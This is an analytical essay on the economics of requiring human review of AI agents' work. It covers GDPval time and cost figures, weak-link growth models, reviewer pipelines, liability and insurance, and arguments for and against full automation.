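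### The last 14%, or a cap of seven

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing, collected from professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average, while grading a comparison took over an hour.

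Suppose a check takes one hour and every draft passes. Someone with an agent then spends one hour on a task that would take seven unaided, which saves 86% of the labour. If the company needs no more work than before, ending review can save only the remaining 14%. But if it wants more, review limits each person to seven times their unaided output, and ending review removes that limit.

The times in the paper's appendix are less favourable to review. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI model's version. Review therefore takes 27% as long as the task, and the T/R ceiling is 3.7 instead of seven. At typical wages, the expert's work costs $361 and the review costs $86, or 24% as much.

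A practised reviewer would probably be faster, because the 109 minutes come from the first time each expert graded a task, with at least two versions to compare. The calculation also assumes that nobody checks the human expert's work, although a supervisor often would. If that check took another 109 minutes, the unaided total would be 513 minutes, the review share would fall to 21%, and the ceiling would rise to 4.7.

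### From 90 times faster to 1.12

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time a company would save in three scenarios. H is the time an expert takes to do the task, R is the time to review a draft, M is the time the model takes to produce one, and w is the model's win rate, the share of its drafts that experts preferred to the human version.

- *Raw speed* ignores quality and review: H/M.
- *One try* has the expert review one draft and redo the task if it falls short: H/(M + R + (1 − w)H).
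- *Repeated tries* has the expert request new drafts until one passes: H/((M + R)/w).

The last two are the earlier formulas for drafts that fail, with the model's running time added.

| Model | Win rate | Raw speed | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
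| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster than an expert. If the model gets one try per task, the expert then spends 109 minutes reviewing the draft and an average of 246 minutes per task redoing failed work. The total is 360 minutes, which is only 12% faster than the expert working alone. GPT-4o was the fastest model and the least useful. Reviewing a draft takes 27% as long as doing the task, and GPT-4o's win rate was below 27%, so an expert who used it would have taken longer than one working alone.

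Most of the 360 minutes are spent on repairs, so the gap between 90 and 1.12 doesn't measure the value lost by requiring human approval. Ending review would eliminate the repairs too, but only because nobody would know which drafts needed them. The company would save 88% of the original labour but would use every draft, including the 61% that experts did not prefer to the human version.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much better. The next table keeps GDPval's times for GPT-5 and raises the pass rate to several hypothetical levels. Its last column shows the share of the original labour that remains when the model gets one try, which is the most that ending review could save.

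| Drafts that pass | One try | Repeated tries | Labour remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.12 times | 1.39 times | 88% |
| 60% | 1.47 times | 2.14 times | 67% |
| 80% | 2.08 times | 2.85 times | 47% |
| 95% | 3.02 times | 3.38 times | 32% |
| 100% | 3.56 times | 3.56 times | 27% |

Better drafts bring large gains even when a person still approves every one. They also mean that ending review would save less labour, because people spend fewer hours on repairs. Once 95% of drafts pass, review takes up most of the remaining time, and speeding it up matters more than improving the drafts. Halving the review time would raise the one-try gain from 3.0 to 5.1 at a 95% pass rate, but only from 1.12 to 1.32 at 39%.

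The results also depend on what counts as a pass. An employer doesn't usually require a draft to beat the work of an expert with 14 years of experience. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, they most often called them "acceptable but subpar" and judged only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If a company accepted every draft except the bad or catastrophic ones, GPT-5's pass rate would be about 82%, and the gain from one try would be 2.2 instead of 1.12.

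On the other hand, GDPval leaves out the time it takes to explain a task. Its instructions were complete, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to an average of 42% of their original length. If a person needed 30 minutes to write full instructions, the gain with perfect drafts would fall from 3.6 to 2.8. Ending review would not recover those 30 minutes, because someone would still have to write the instructions.

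### How much more work does anybody want?

Demand determines whether the cost of review or the limit it puts on output matters more. A company must file its annual accounts only once a year, however cheap they become to prepare, so ending review of them can save only the cost of the review. A software company with a long list of features that customers would pay for may care much more about the limit on output.

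Most work lies between these cases. Economists describe where it lies with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that GDPval tasks sell for what they cost to produce, and that every AI draft is sound, so review prevents no losses. An expert's version costs $361, a reviewed AI draft costs about $87, and an unreviewed draft costs 76 cents, which covers GPT-5's computing.

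The next table shows output as a multiple of its original level and the gain to customers as a multiple of their original spending. The gain to customers is the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay.

| Elasticity | Output with review | Output without review | Gain with review | Further gain from ending review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
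| 1 | 4.2 | 474 | 1.4 | 4.7 |

If the price elasticity of demand is zero, customers buy the same amount at any price. Agents with human review then deliver three quarters of the possible gain, and ending review adds the rest. If the elasticity is one, customers spend the same total as before. With review, nearly all of that money pays for people's time, so the company keeps about as many staff, who produce 4.2 times as much. Ending review would then be worth more than three times as much to customers as the gain from agents with review.

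Even in that case, the difference in output overstates the value lost to review. Output is more than 100 times as high without review as with it, but the additional items are the ones that customers value least. On average, each would be worth only about $3.60 more than it costs. A company with limited review time would approve the most valuable work first, so it would lose mostly these less valuable items.

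Nobody knows how demand would respond to a price cut of more than 99%. A manager who receives 474 reports instead of one still has to read them, so demand probably weakens long before output reaches that level. Total app use did not rise when the new apps reached the app stores, so some of the extra output may have almost no value.

### Software output in 2031

Chen and Stratton have tried to estimate what slow review will cost the software industry. Woodruff reports their simulation of the next five years, which appears in the November version of their paper. In the simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%.

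Output in 2031 would therefore be 2.8 times as high with fast review as with slow review, growing by about 35% a year instead of just under 10%. The plateau occurs because, in their model, more code cannot fully make up for a lack of review. The production model that other economists fitted to early GitHub data implied a similar limit of 59%, but this may be a coincidence because the two models use different data.

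The forecast relies on strong assumptions that coding will keep speeding up for years and that review will either stay at its current pace or speed up equally fast. Review will probably speed up, but less than coding. In the underlying model, AI can change the quality of code as well as the amount. If agents' drafts improve, reviewers will send fewer back, and output could rise even if each review takes as long as it does now.

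Both scenarios keep review, so the difference between them is the value of faster review, not of ending approval. People might gain much of that value by submitting smaller changes, writing better tests and using tools that make changes easier to understand. Woodruff warns that a company can also make review look faster by letting software approve more changes, or by setting approval-time targets that staff meet by reading less. The records would show the same fall in approval time whether review had become more efficient or less thorough, and Woodruff expects the 341.4% figure to increase the pressure on firms to cut real review.

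Adopting AI review tools has not been enough to reach the faster path so far. In the November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing, and approval took 56% longer than before firms used agents.

The simulation also measures the amount of software, not its value. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the study, points out that productivity depends on whether more useful features reach customers. If firms build the most useful features first, a 341% increase in output will increase value by less than 341%.

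### Weak links in a whole economy

A company can buy what it lacks from others, but an economy as a whole cannot. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study how far the tasks that people still do slowly would hold back growth. They treat production as a chain of tasks, all of them essential, and call the scarce ones weak links. In its simplest form, total output is

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

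where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the individual tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative. A task with infinite output then contributes zero to the sum, so if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the one that remained.

Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. The table shows what happens when machines make the output of some tasks unlimited and the same workers stay on the others.

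| Tasks with unlimited output | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 times the original |
| 10 | 2 times |
| 15 | 4 times |
| 19 | 20 times |
| 20 | no limit |

If workers moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, the gains would be larger. With 10 tasks automated, output would be four times the original instead of twice. But most of the growth would still come at the end.

If human approval were one of the 20 tasks, removing it while the other 19 were still slow would add about 5% to output. Once machines had taken over the other 19, removing it would lift the last limit on growth. The value forgone by requiring approval could therefore be small now and very large later, even if reviewers' work did not change.

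Faster approval is worth less when other steps are slow, as in scientific research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate, based on more than 207,000 scientific sessions with Claude, that AI might multiply scientific output by up to 16 times. With current technology, the estimated gain is about twofold in computational fields. Laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry, so a biologist who stopped checking an agent's analysis would still have to wait for cells to grow.

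American history supports Jones and Tonetti's emphasis on the tasks that remain. They estimate that within individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They also calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more labour and capital cannot explain. Making machines better at the same tasks soon brings little benefit, because people still do the others slowly.

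This is the best economic argument against a permanent rule that people must approve everything. Such a rule would keep one task for people while machines took over the rest, and its cost would rise every year. But the historical estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks machines took over in each year, which they call their "heroic measurement".

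Their forecasts vary widely. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead begins to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Even then, growth explodes only once machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of what may remain for people. Computers can invert a matrix extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

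Critics think machines will take over the remaining tasks much sooner. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth. If the critics are right, the cost of required approval will also rise sooner, because there will be fewer other slow steps that would have delayed the work anyway.

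### Subtracting the losses that review prevents

All these figures for the benefit of faster or less review don't subtract the losses from mistakes that review would have caught. Weak links make some of those losses very large. In the economy with 20 tasks, making one task ten times faster raises total output by about 5%, while making it ten times slower cuts total output by 31%. If unreviewed agents usually made a task ten times faster but sometimes made it ten times slower, the losses would outweigh the gains if the slowdowns lasted more than about 13% of the time. If the task stopped completely, total output would fall to zero.

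Jones also argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can be very costly. For example, a malicious user of an AI system with superhuman programming skills could attack the financial system. Requiring human approval for changes to a payment network might prevent such an attack, but reviewing routine reports would not.

GDPval provides figures for applying the earlier rule for when review pays to ordinary professional work. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. If that rate applied to all of the 61% of drafts that did not win, about 1.8% of all drafts would be catastrophic. Assuming each catastrophic draft costs the company $10,000, it would lose an average of $183 per task without review.

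Review costs $86 per task. If reviewers catch 39% of the catastrophic drafts, as programmers did with hidden faults in the earlier test, review prevents a loss of $71 per task, so requiring it forgoes $15. If they catch 60%, it prevents a loss of $110, and the company gains $24 by requiring it. GDPval did not measure how many such errors reviewers catch. Experts who graded the same GDPval comparison agreed only 71% of the time.

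This calculation leaves out drafts that were bad but not catastrophic. Including them would strengthen the case for review. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes of both kinds, which would weaken it. The assumed cost of $10,000 matters even more. A clumsy sales presentation costs far less than that and a wrong diagnosis may cost far more, so we can't use one average to justify the same rule for both.

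### Why there is no reliable total

Workers in the occupations GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States, and review costs 24% as much as the original work. Multiplying the two gives a naive estimate of about $700 billion a year for the cost of required approval.

That figure would be close to meaningless. It assumes that agents can already do all the work in these occupations, that every draft passes and that people now check every draft. GDPval includes only self-contained computer tasks, and leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, a company's own software or unwritten knowledge. The figure also counts all spending on review as waste, because it ignores the losses that reviewers prevent by catching errors. It also assumes fixed output, so it could be far too low if cheaper work led customers to buy much more.

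Economists disagree about the total economic effect of AI, and the value lost by requiring approval would be one part of that effect. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and put the figure at 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1% higher on the first estimate and about 7% higher on the second. Both estimates predate most of the agents now in use.

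Surveys of companies have not settled how much value is lost by requiring human approval. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 executives about AI and found that most firms had adopted it but used it only lightly. They also found a productivity paradox like those of earlier technologies, which they think probably reflects a delay before AI's benefits show up in revenue. If so, researchers cannot yet use revenue to estimate how much larger those benefits would have been without human approval.

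None of the growth models has a separate term for approval. A task may remain with people because the law requires a person to approve it, because machines cannot do it, or because customers prefer a person. Dropping the requirement would make a difference only in the first case, and the data that Jones and Tonetti use do not distinguish between these reasons.

The closest to a direct measurement is the 25% rise in pull requests among the businesses that chose to let Claude Code run with fewer approvals, but that figure does not include the value of the code or the cost of mistakes. A company could get a better figure by dropping approval for a random half of one kind of low-risk work, then comparing the finished output and the cost of errors in the two halves. The result would be the forgone value for one task at that company, and it could be quite different even for a similar task.

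## Does replacing labour require removing people from the loop?

Suppose 100 people do a job, and agents become good enough at it that a person can check each item in a tenth of the time it used to take to produce. Ten reviewers can then approve the same output. The company has replaced 90% of the labour, and a person still approves every item.

The last step of the argument, that replacing labour on a large scale requires removing people from the loop, is therefore false as a general rule. In this example, 90 people lose their jobs even though the remaining ten read everything, and ending approval would save only those last ten salaries.

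### When the step holds

The number of reviewers a company needs also depends on how much more customers buy as the price falls. If agents cost almost nothing and prices fall in proportion to costs, a review share of 10% cuts the price by 90%.

| Price elasticity of demand | Output | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times the original | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 |
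| 1.5 | 32 times | 316 |

At an elasticity of one, the company needs as many people as before, but all of them now do review, and at a higher elasticity it needs more people. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives a historical parallel in which jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much farther in an hour, and air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose. At software firms, agents have so far moved engineers' time from coding to review without a measurable fall in employment.

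The step does hold when a company runs out of reviewers. If only 20 of the 100 people know the work well enough to approve it, the company can double its output but can't raise it tenfold. To increase output further, it has to train more reviewers, find a quicker way to check the work or let some work through unreviewed.

Replacing labour also requires removing people from the loop when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. If checking takes 90% as long, the company still needs 90 of its 100 people, and it can replace more of them only if it stops checking every item. Waymo faced this problem while its cars had safety drivers. Bad drafts can look like the same problem. If a check takes a tenth of the time but half the drafts fail and people redo them, the company needs 60 people, 50 of them to redo failed drafts. A better agent would make those 50 unnecessary even if people still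 checked every draft.

Replacing all human labour requires removing people from the loop by definition, because approving is labour. Replacing 99% of it would still allow some human review. One reviewer could replace ten if the agents sent only one item in ten for approval, but then people would no longer approve everything.

### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

Even if each company can replace most of its labour while keeping human approval, that approval could still make the whole economy poorer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) studies a related restriction by comparing an economy where AI agents can do jobs alone with one where they can only advise people.

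The model builds on Garicano's, in which workers pass the problems they can't solve to someone who knows more. A person's level of knowledge is the share of problems they can solve. A solved problem produces one unit of output, and an unsolved one produces nothing. The people who know least become workers, and those who know most become "solvers", who spend some of their time on each question passed to them. All AI agents have the same fixed level of knowledge, and computing power is so plentiful that there are more agents than people can work with.

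Total output is always higher when agents can work alone, because they can take on problems themselves. If they can only advise, many of them go unused.

AI that can only give advice mostly helps the people who know least, who get free help without agents competing for their work. AI that works alone mostly helps experts, who can leave routine work to cheap agents and spend their time on hard problems. People who know exactly as much as this AI are always worse off with it.

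The wages below come from solving the model with the values Ide and Talamàs use in their diagrams. Knowledge is spread evenly across the population, and each question takes half a unit of the solver's time. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

| AI in the economy | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
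| Solves 42.5% of problems, only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| Solves 42.5% of problems, works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Solves 85% of problems, only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Solves 85% of problems, works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 |

The average wage is higher with the weaker AI if agents work alone, but with the stronger AI it is higher if they only advise, even though total output is lower. With three of the stronger agents per person, total output would be about 3.3 per person if the agents worked alone, but only 0.71 of that 3.3 would be wages, and the rest would go to whoever owns the computers. If the agents only advised, output would be 0.87 per person, all of it wages.

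These results depend on there always being more problems worth solving than people and agents can take on, so that nobody is unemployed. When Ide and Talamàs drop this assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The most knowledgeable people gain only while they can solve problems that the AI can't, and they too would lose if it could solve everything. The model also limits firms to two layers, although many of the results carry over to taller firms.

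The model's most important assumption for the question of human approval is that mistakes do no harm. A failed attempt produces nothing but costs no one money, and an agent always detects when it is stuck. The model therefore can't measure the value of checking an agent's work.

Allowing AI only to advise is also much more restrictive than requiring people to approve its work. Suppose people had to approve everything that the three agents per person produced, and each check took a tenth of the time needed to do the work. People would spend 30% of their time checking, and the economy would keep all of the agents' sound output. Approval would limit output only above ten agents per person. The gain in output from letting agents work alone is thus a poor estimate of the output lost by requiring approval.

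Ide and Talamàs point to evidence for both parts of their theory. Several studies found that AI assistants helped less skilled workers most, for example in customer support. Berger and colleagues (2024) found that after ChatGPT appeared, job advertisements fell for entry-level office work and rose for executives, as the theory predicts when firms treat AI as a basic worker. The advertisements are weaker evidence than the experiments with AI assistants, because much else changed in the labour market in those years.

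### Who will the reviewers be in 20 years?

The company with ten reviewers may have trouble replacing them when they retire. Suppose a reviewer needs ten years of practice and then reviews for 20 more. If the reviewers' ages are evenly spread, five will retire within ten years, and the juniors who would have succeeded them were among the 90 people the company no longer employs.

Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and give it as one of two reasons why human review may not last. In their model, the stock of human experience changes over time according to

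growth of experience = δ × study^γ × practice^(1−γ) − d × experience

Here δ is the speed of learning, d is the rate at which experience fades, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of study relative to practice. If γ is 0.3 and people study as much as before, cutting practice by 90% eventually reduces experience to a fifth of its old level. Studying ten times as much would raise this to only about 40%. Simulated practice can make up for the lost practice to the extent that it resembles the real work.

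Training enough new reviewers would cost less than the theory might suggest. To replace its ten reviewers as they retire, the company needs one new reviewer every two years, which means employing five trainees at any time. This would reduce the labour saved from 90% to 85%. But a trained reviewer can leave for a competitor, so the company that paid for the training may get little of the benefit. Brynjolfsson makes this point about training in general and argues that governments should pay for it or reward companies that provide it. Otherwise, every company may wait for the others to train people.

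Some evidence suggests that entry-level work is shrinking. Catalini and colleagues cite 2025 research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Employment fell mainly where companies used AI to do the work, and held steady or grew where AI assisted people. Catalini and colleagues also cite Beane's 2019 research on robotic surgery, in which trainee surgeons had to pick up essential skills through unofficial "shadow learning".

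None of this shows a shortage of reviewers, which would take years to appear. Juniors may also learn from different work. In a 2022 survey of merger lawyers, which Ide and Talamàs cite, AI took over document review and junior lawyers spent more time on clients and legal analysis. In investment banking, by contrast, Beane and Anthony (2024) found that junior analysts had less contact with senior partners as AI took over their tasks. The outcome seems to depend on whether companies give juniors harder work or hire fewer of them. Experience does appear to matter for review, since in the earlier test advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden faults than beginners did.

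The other reason Catalini and colleagues give is the "codifier's curse", in which experts train their own replacements. When the invoice clerk moves a restaurant bill from "travel" to "entertainment", the system records the correction, and after enough corrections it can classify restaurant bills without the clerk. Experts as a group might do better to refuse to have their judgement recorded. But if one refuses, the company can pay another who knows much the same things, so each has a reason to accept the money.

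Companies do record expert judgement for this purpose. Anthropic, for example, turns every past incident into a test for its AI reviewer. It is less clear how many experts have lost work as a result. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), who argue that AI moves knowledge and the right to make decisions from local experts to central systems. Their argument is about where the technology leads, so it is weaker evidence than the employment figures for young workers.

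Catalini and colleagues expect the two effects to reinforce each other, but they could partly cancel out. If machines learn to check as well as experts, a company needs fewer reviewers and a shortage of them matters less. The danger is that machines learn only the common cases, companies stop training people, and nobody is left who can recognise the rare ones. For example, if software handles all the ordinary invoices, a new clerk gets little practice at spotting forged ones.

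### Who pays when nobody checks?

A company may also drop review even when it still has good reviewers, because somebody else pays for the mistakes. In the earlier example, a $5 check prevents an average loss of $12 per item, so it is worth doing. But if the company bears only 30% of the losses, and its customers or the public the rest, review saves the company $3.60 and costs it $5. Skipping the check makes the company $1.40 better off per item and everyone else $8.40 worse off.

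Catalini and colleagues call the harm from such work a "Trojan horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, and this one is hard to see because the work looks sound until the damage appears. Their examples include a program that passes every test but contains a security flaw, and an AI tutor that students like because it gives them the answers, so they learn little.

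The 2010 Flash Crash is a stronger historical example than Zillow's home-buying business. In the crash, trading algorithms reacted to a large sale, and buyers for American shares vanished within minutes, which affected investors who had nothing to do with the original trade. Zillow closed the home-buying business in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued houses, but the company bore the risk itself, so it already had a strong reason to check the model's valuations.

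One response is *liability*, which makes a company pay for the harm its agents cause. In the example, the company would choose human review once it bore more than about 42% of the losses. Liability lets the company use a cheaper machine check instead if that works as well. It suits cases such as Air Canada's chatbot, where the passenger knew who had misled him and could prove his loss. It works badly when victims can't trace the harm, or when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A firm with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether its agents cause $100 million of damage or $10 billion.

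Catalini and colleagues therefore propose requiring companies that run highly autonomous agents to post financial guarantees or buy insurance in proportion to the possible harm. An insurer can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But insurers need to know how often agents fail, so regulators would first have to require standard incident reports and records of what the agents did.

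AI failures are much harder to insure when many companies use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If one fault in a shared model causes all the failures, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the worst risks of very advanced AI.

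*Required checks* can help where liability and insurance fail, because they apply before the harm occurs and don't depend on the company's ability to pay for it. But a company can obey the rule without really checking, like the clerk who clicks "accept" 500 times. Catalini and colleagues prefer to make companies bear the cost of their risks instead of prescribing how they work. They would also give some legal protection to companies whose systems have independent audits, reliable records and ways to undo mistakes. That protection could fail in the same way. They cite Wu (2025), who found that when regulators relied on a specific measure, such as a crash-test dummy, many organisations improved their test results more than the safety the test was meant to measure.

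Holding a company liable for its agents' mistakes seems enough for small losses that victims can trace, such as a wrong refund. Requiring human approval is easier to justify for actions that could do more damage than the company could pay for, such as a change to a payment network. There are few such actions, so a rule limited to them would barely slow the replacement of labour.

### The case for full automation

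Some people want to remove the last human reviewers too. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) announces a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, with the aim of automating the whole economy. It puts the potential market at total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

Six months later, in *The future of AI is already written* (2025), the same three founders argued that full automation is inevitable. They conclude that technologies arrive once their ingredients exist, whatever anyone prefers, because inventors often reach the same idea independently, as Hall and Héroult did in 1886 with the process still used to make aluminium. They argue that societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one with unique advantages, such as nuclear weapons. They also think full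 automation is desirable, because it would bring material abundance and medical cures that could greatly lengthen people's lives.

Their main economic argument compares two ways to clean a room. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the person's time limits how many rooms get cleaned. A company with 1,000 robots can clean 1,000 rooms at once with no workers.

This comparison leaves out the supervisor who inspects the rooms. If a room takes 30 minutes to clean and three to inspect, one person can approve the work of many robots and the company saves 90% of the labour. If the same were true of all work, agents with human approval could replace $16.2 trillion of the $18 trillion in American wages, and ending approval would add the remaining $1.8 trillion. That is still a huge sum, and it would grow if demand for the work grew. But most of the labour that Mechanize wants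 to replace could be replaced with people still approving the work.

Their point about nuclear power also weakens their conclusion. By their reasoning, governments can restrict a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. A supervised agent is such a substitute for an unsupervised one when its work is quick to check. But if checking takes as long as doing the work, there is no close substitute, and a ban on unsupervised agents would be much harder to maintain.

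Drago's *Technocalvinism* gives the most detailed reply. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, so a society can have an invention and not adopt it. Governments also subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal, as it now can. He also asks why a company that believes its goal is inevitable needs to recruit anyone to reach it. He thinks people will pay for tools that keep them employable, and that investors and engineers should build those tools soon, while most people still have wages to spend.

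Renewable energy is good evidence against the claim that nobody can steer technology. The comparison with AI is less certain, because a solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal plant and only had to become cheap, while a person with an AI assistant has to compete with agents that may cost less and can run without breaks. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of the view that technology shapes society but objects that Barnett and colleagues offer almost no argument that the result would be good. Kulveit says they ignore the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together.

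### The case for AI that complements workers

Brynjolfsson's case for using AI to help workers instead of replacing them is mainly about power. When AI lets people do things they could not do before, employers still need those workers, who can insist on a share of what they produce. Workers lose that bargaining power when AI copies what they already do. A government could still share out the wealth, but people whose labour was no longer needed would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. Brynjolfsson calls this the "Turing trap", after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by whether they can pass for human.

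Brynjolfsson also argues that copying human work creates less value than doing new things. If the ancient Greeks had automated everything they did, they would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts but no modern medicine. Most of the wealth created since then has come from new goods. Yet the American tax system favours replacing workers. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a company without employees pays no payroll tax. Brynjolfsson would remove these advantages instead of slowing the technology.

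The example of the Greeks is weaker against today's agents, which can also help invent new goods. The argument about power is stronger because it doesn't depend on that example. Required approval gives workers real bargaining power only where few people are qualified to approve the work. Although the company can't operate without reviewers, its ten reviewers can't demand much if many of their 90 former colleagues could do the same job.

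Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that replacing one person's skill can help many others. London taxi drivers typically spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Phone maps made that skill nearly worthless, and taxi drivers' wages fell, but anyone who could drive could now do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber.

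In their model, a job combines a task that needs a particular skill with one that anybody can do. If AI takes over the skilled task and many people lack the skill, more people can do the job and total wages can rise. If everyone already has the skill, automating it can lower wages. The effect on wages therefore depends more on who has the skill than on whether engineers set out to copy people or assist them.

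Copying a human skill can help workers, but the benefit lasts only while people are still paid to do the rest of the job. Phone maps took over navigation and left the driving to people, whereas Waymo's cars do both.
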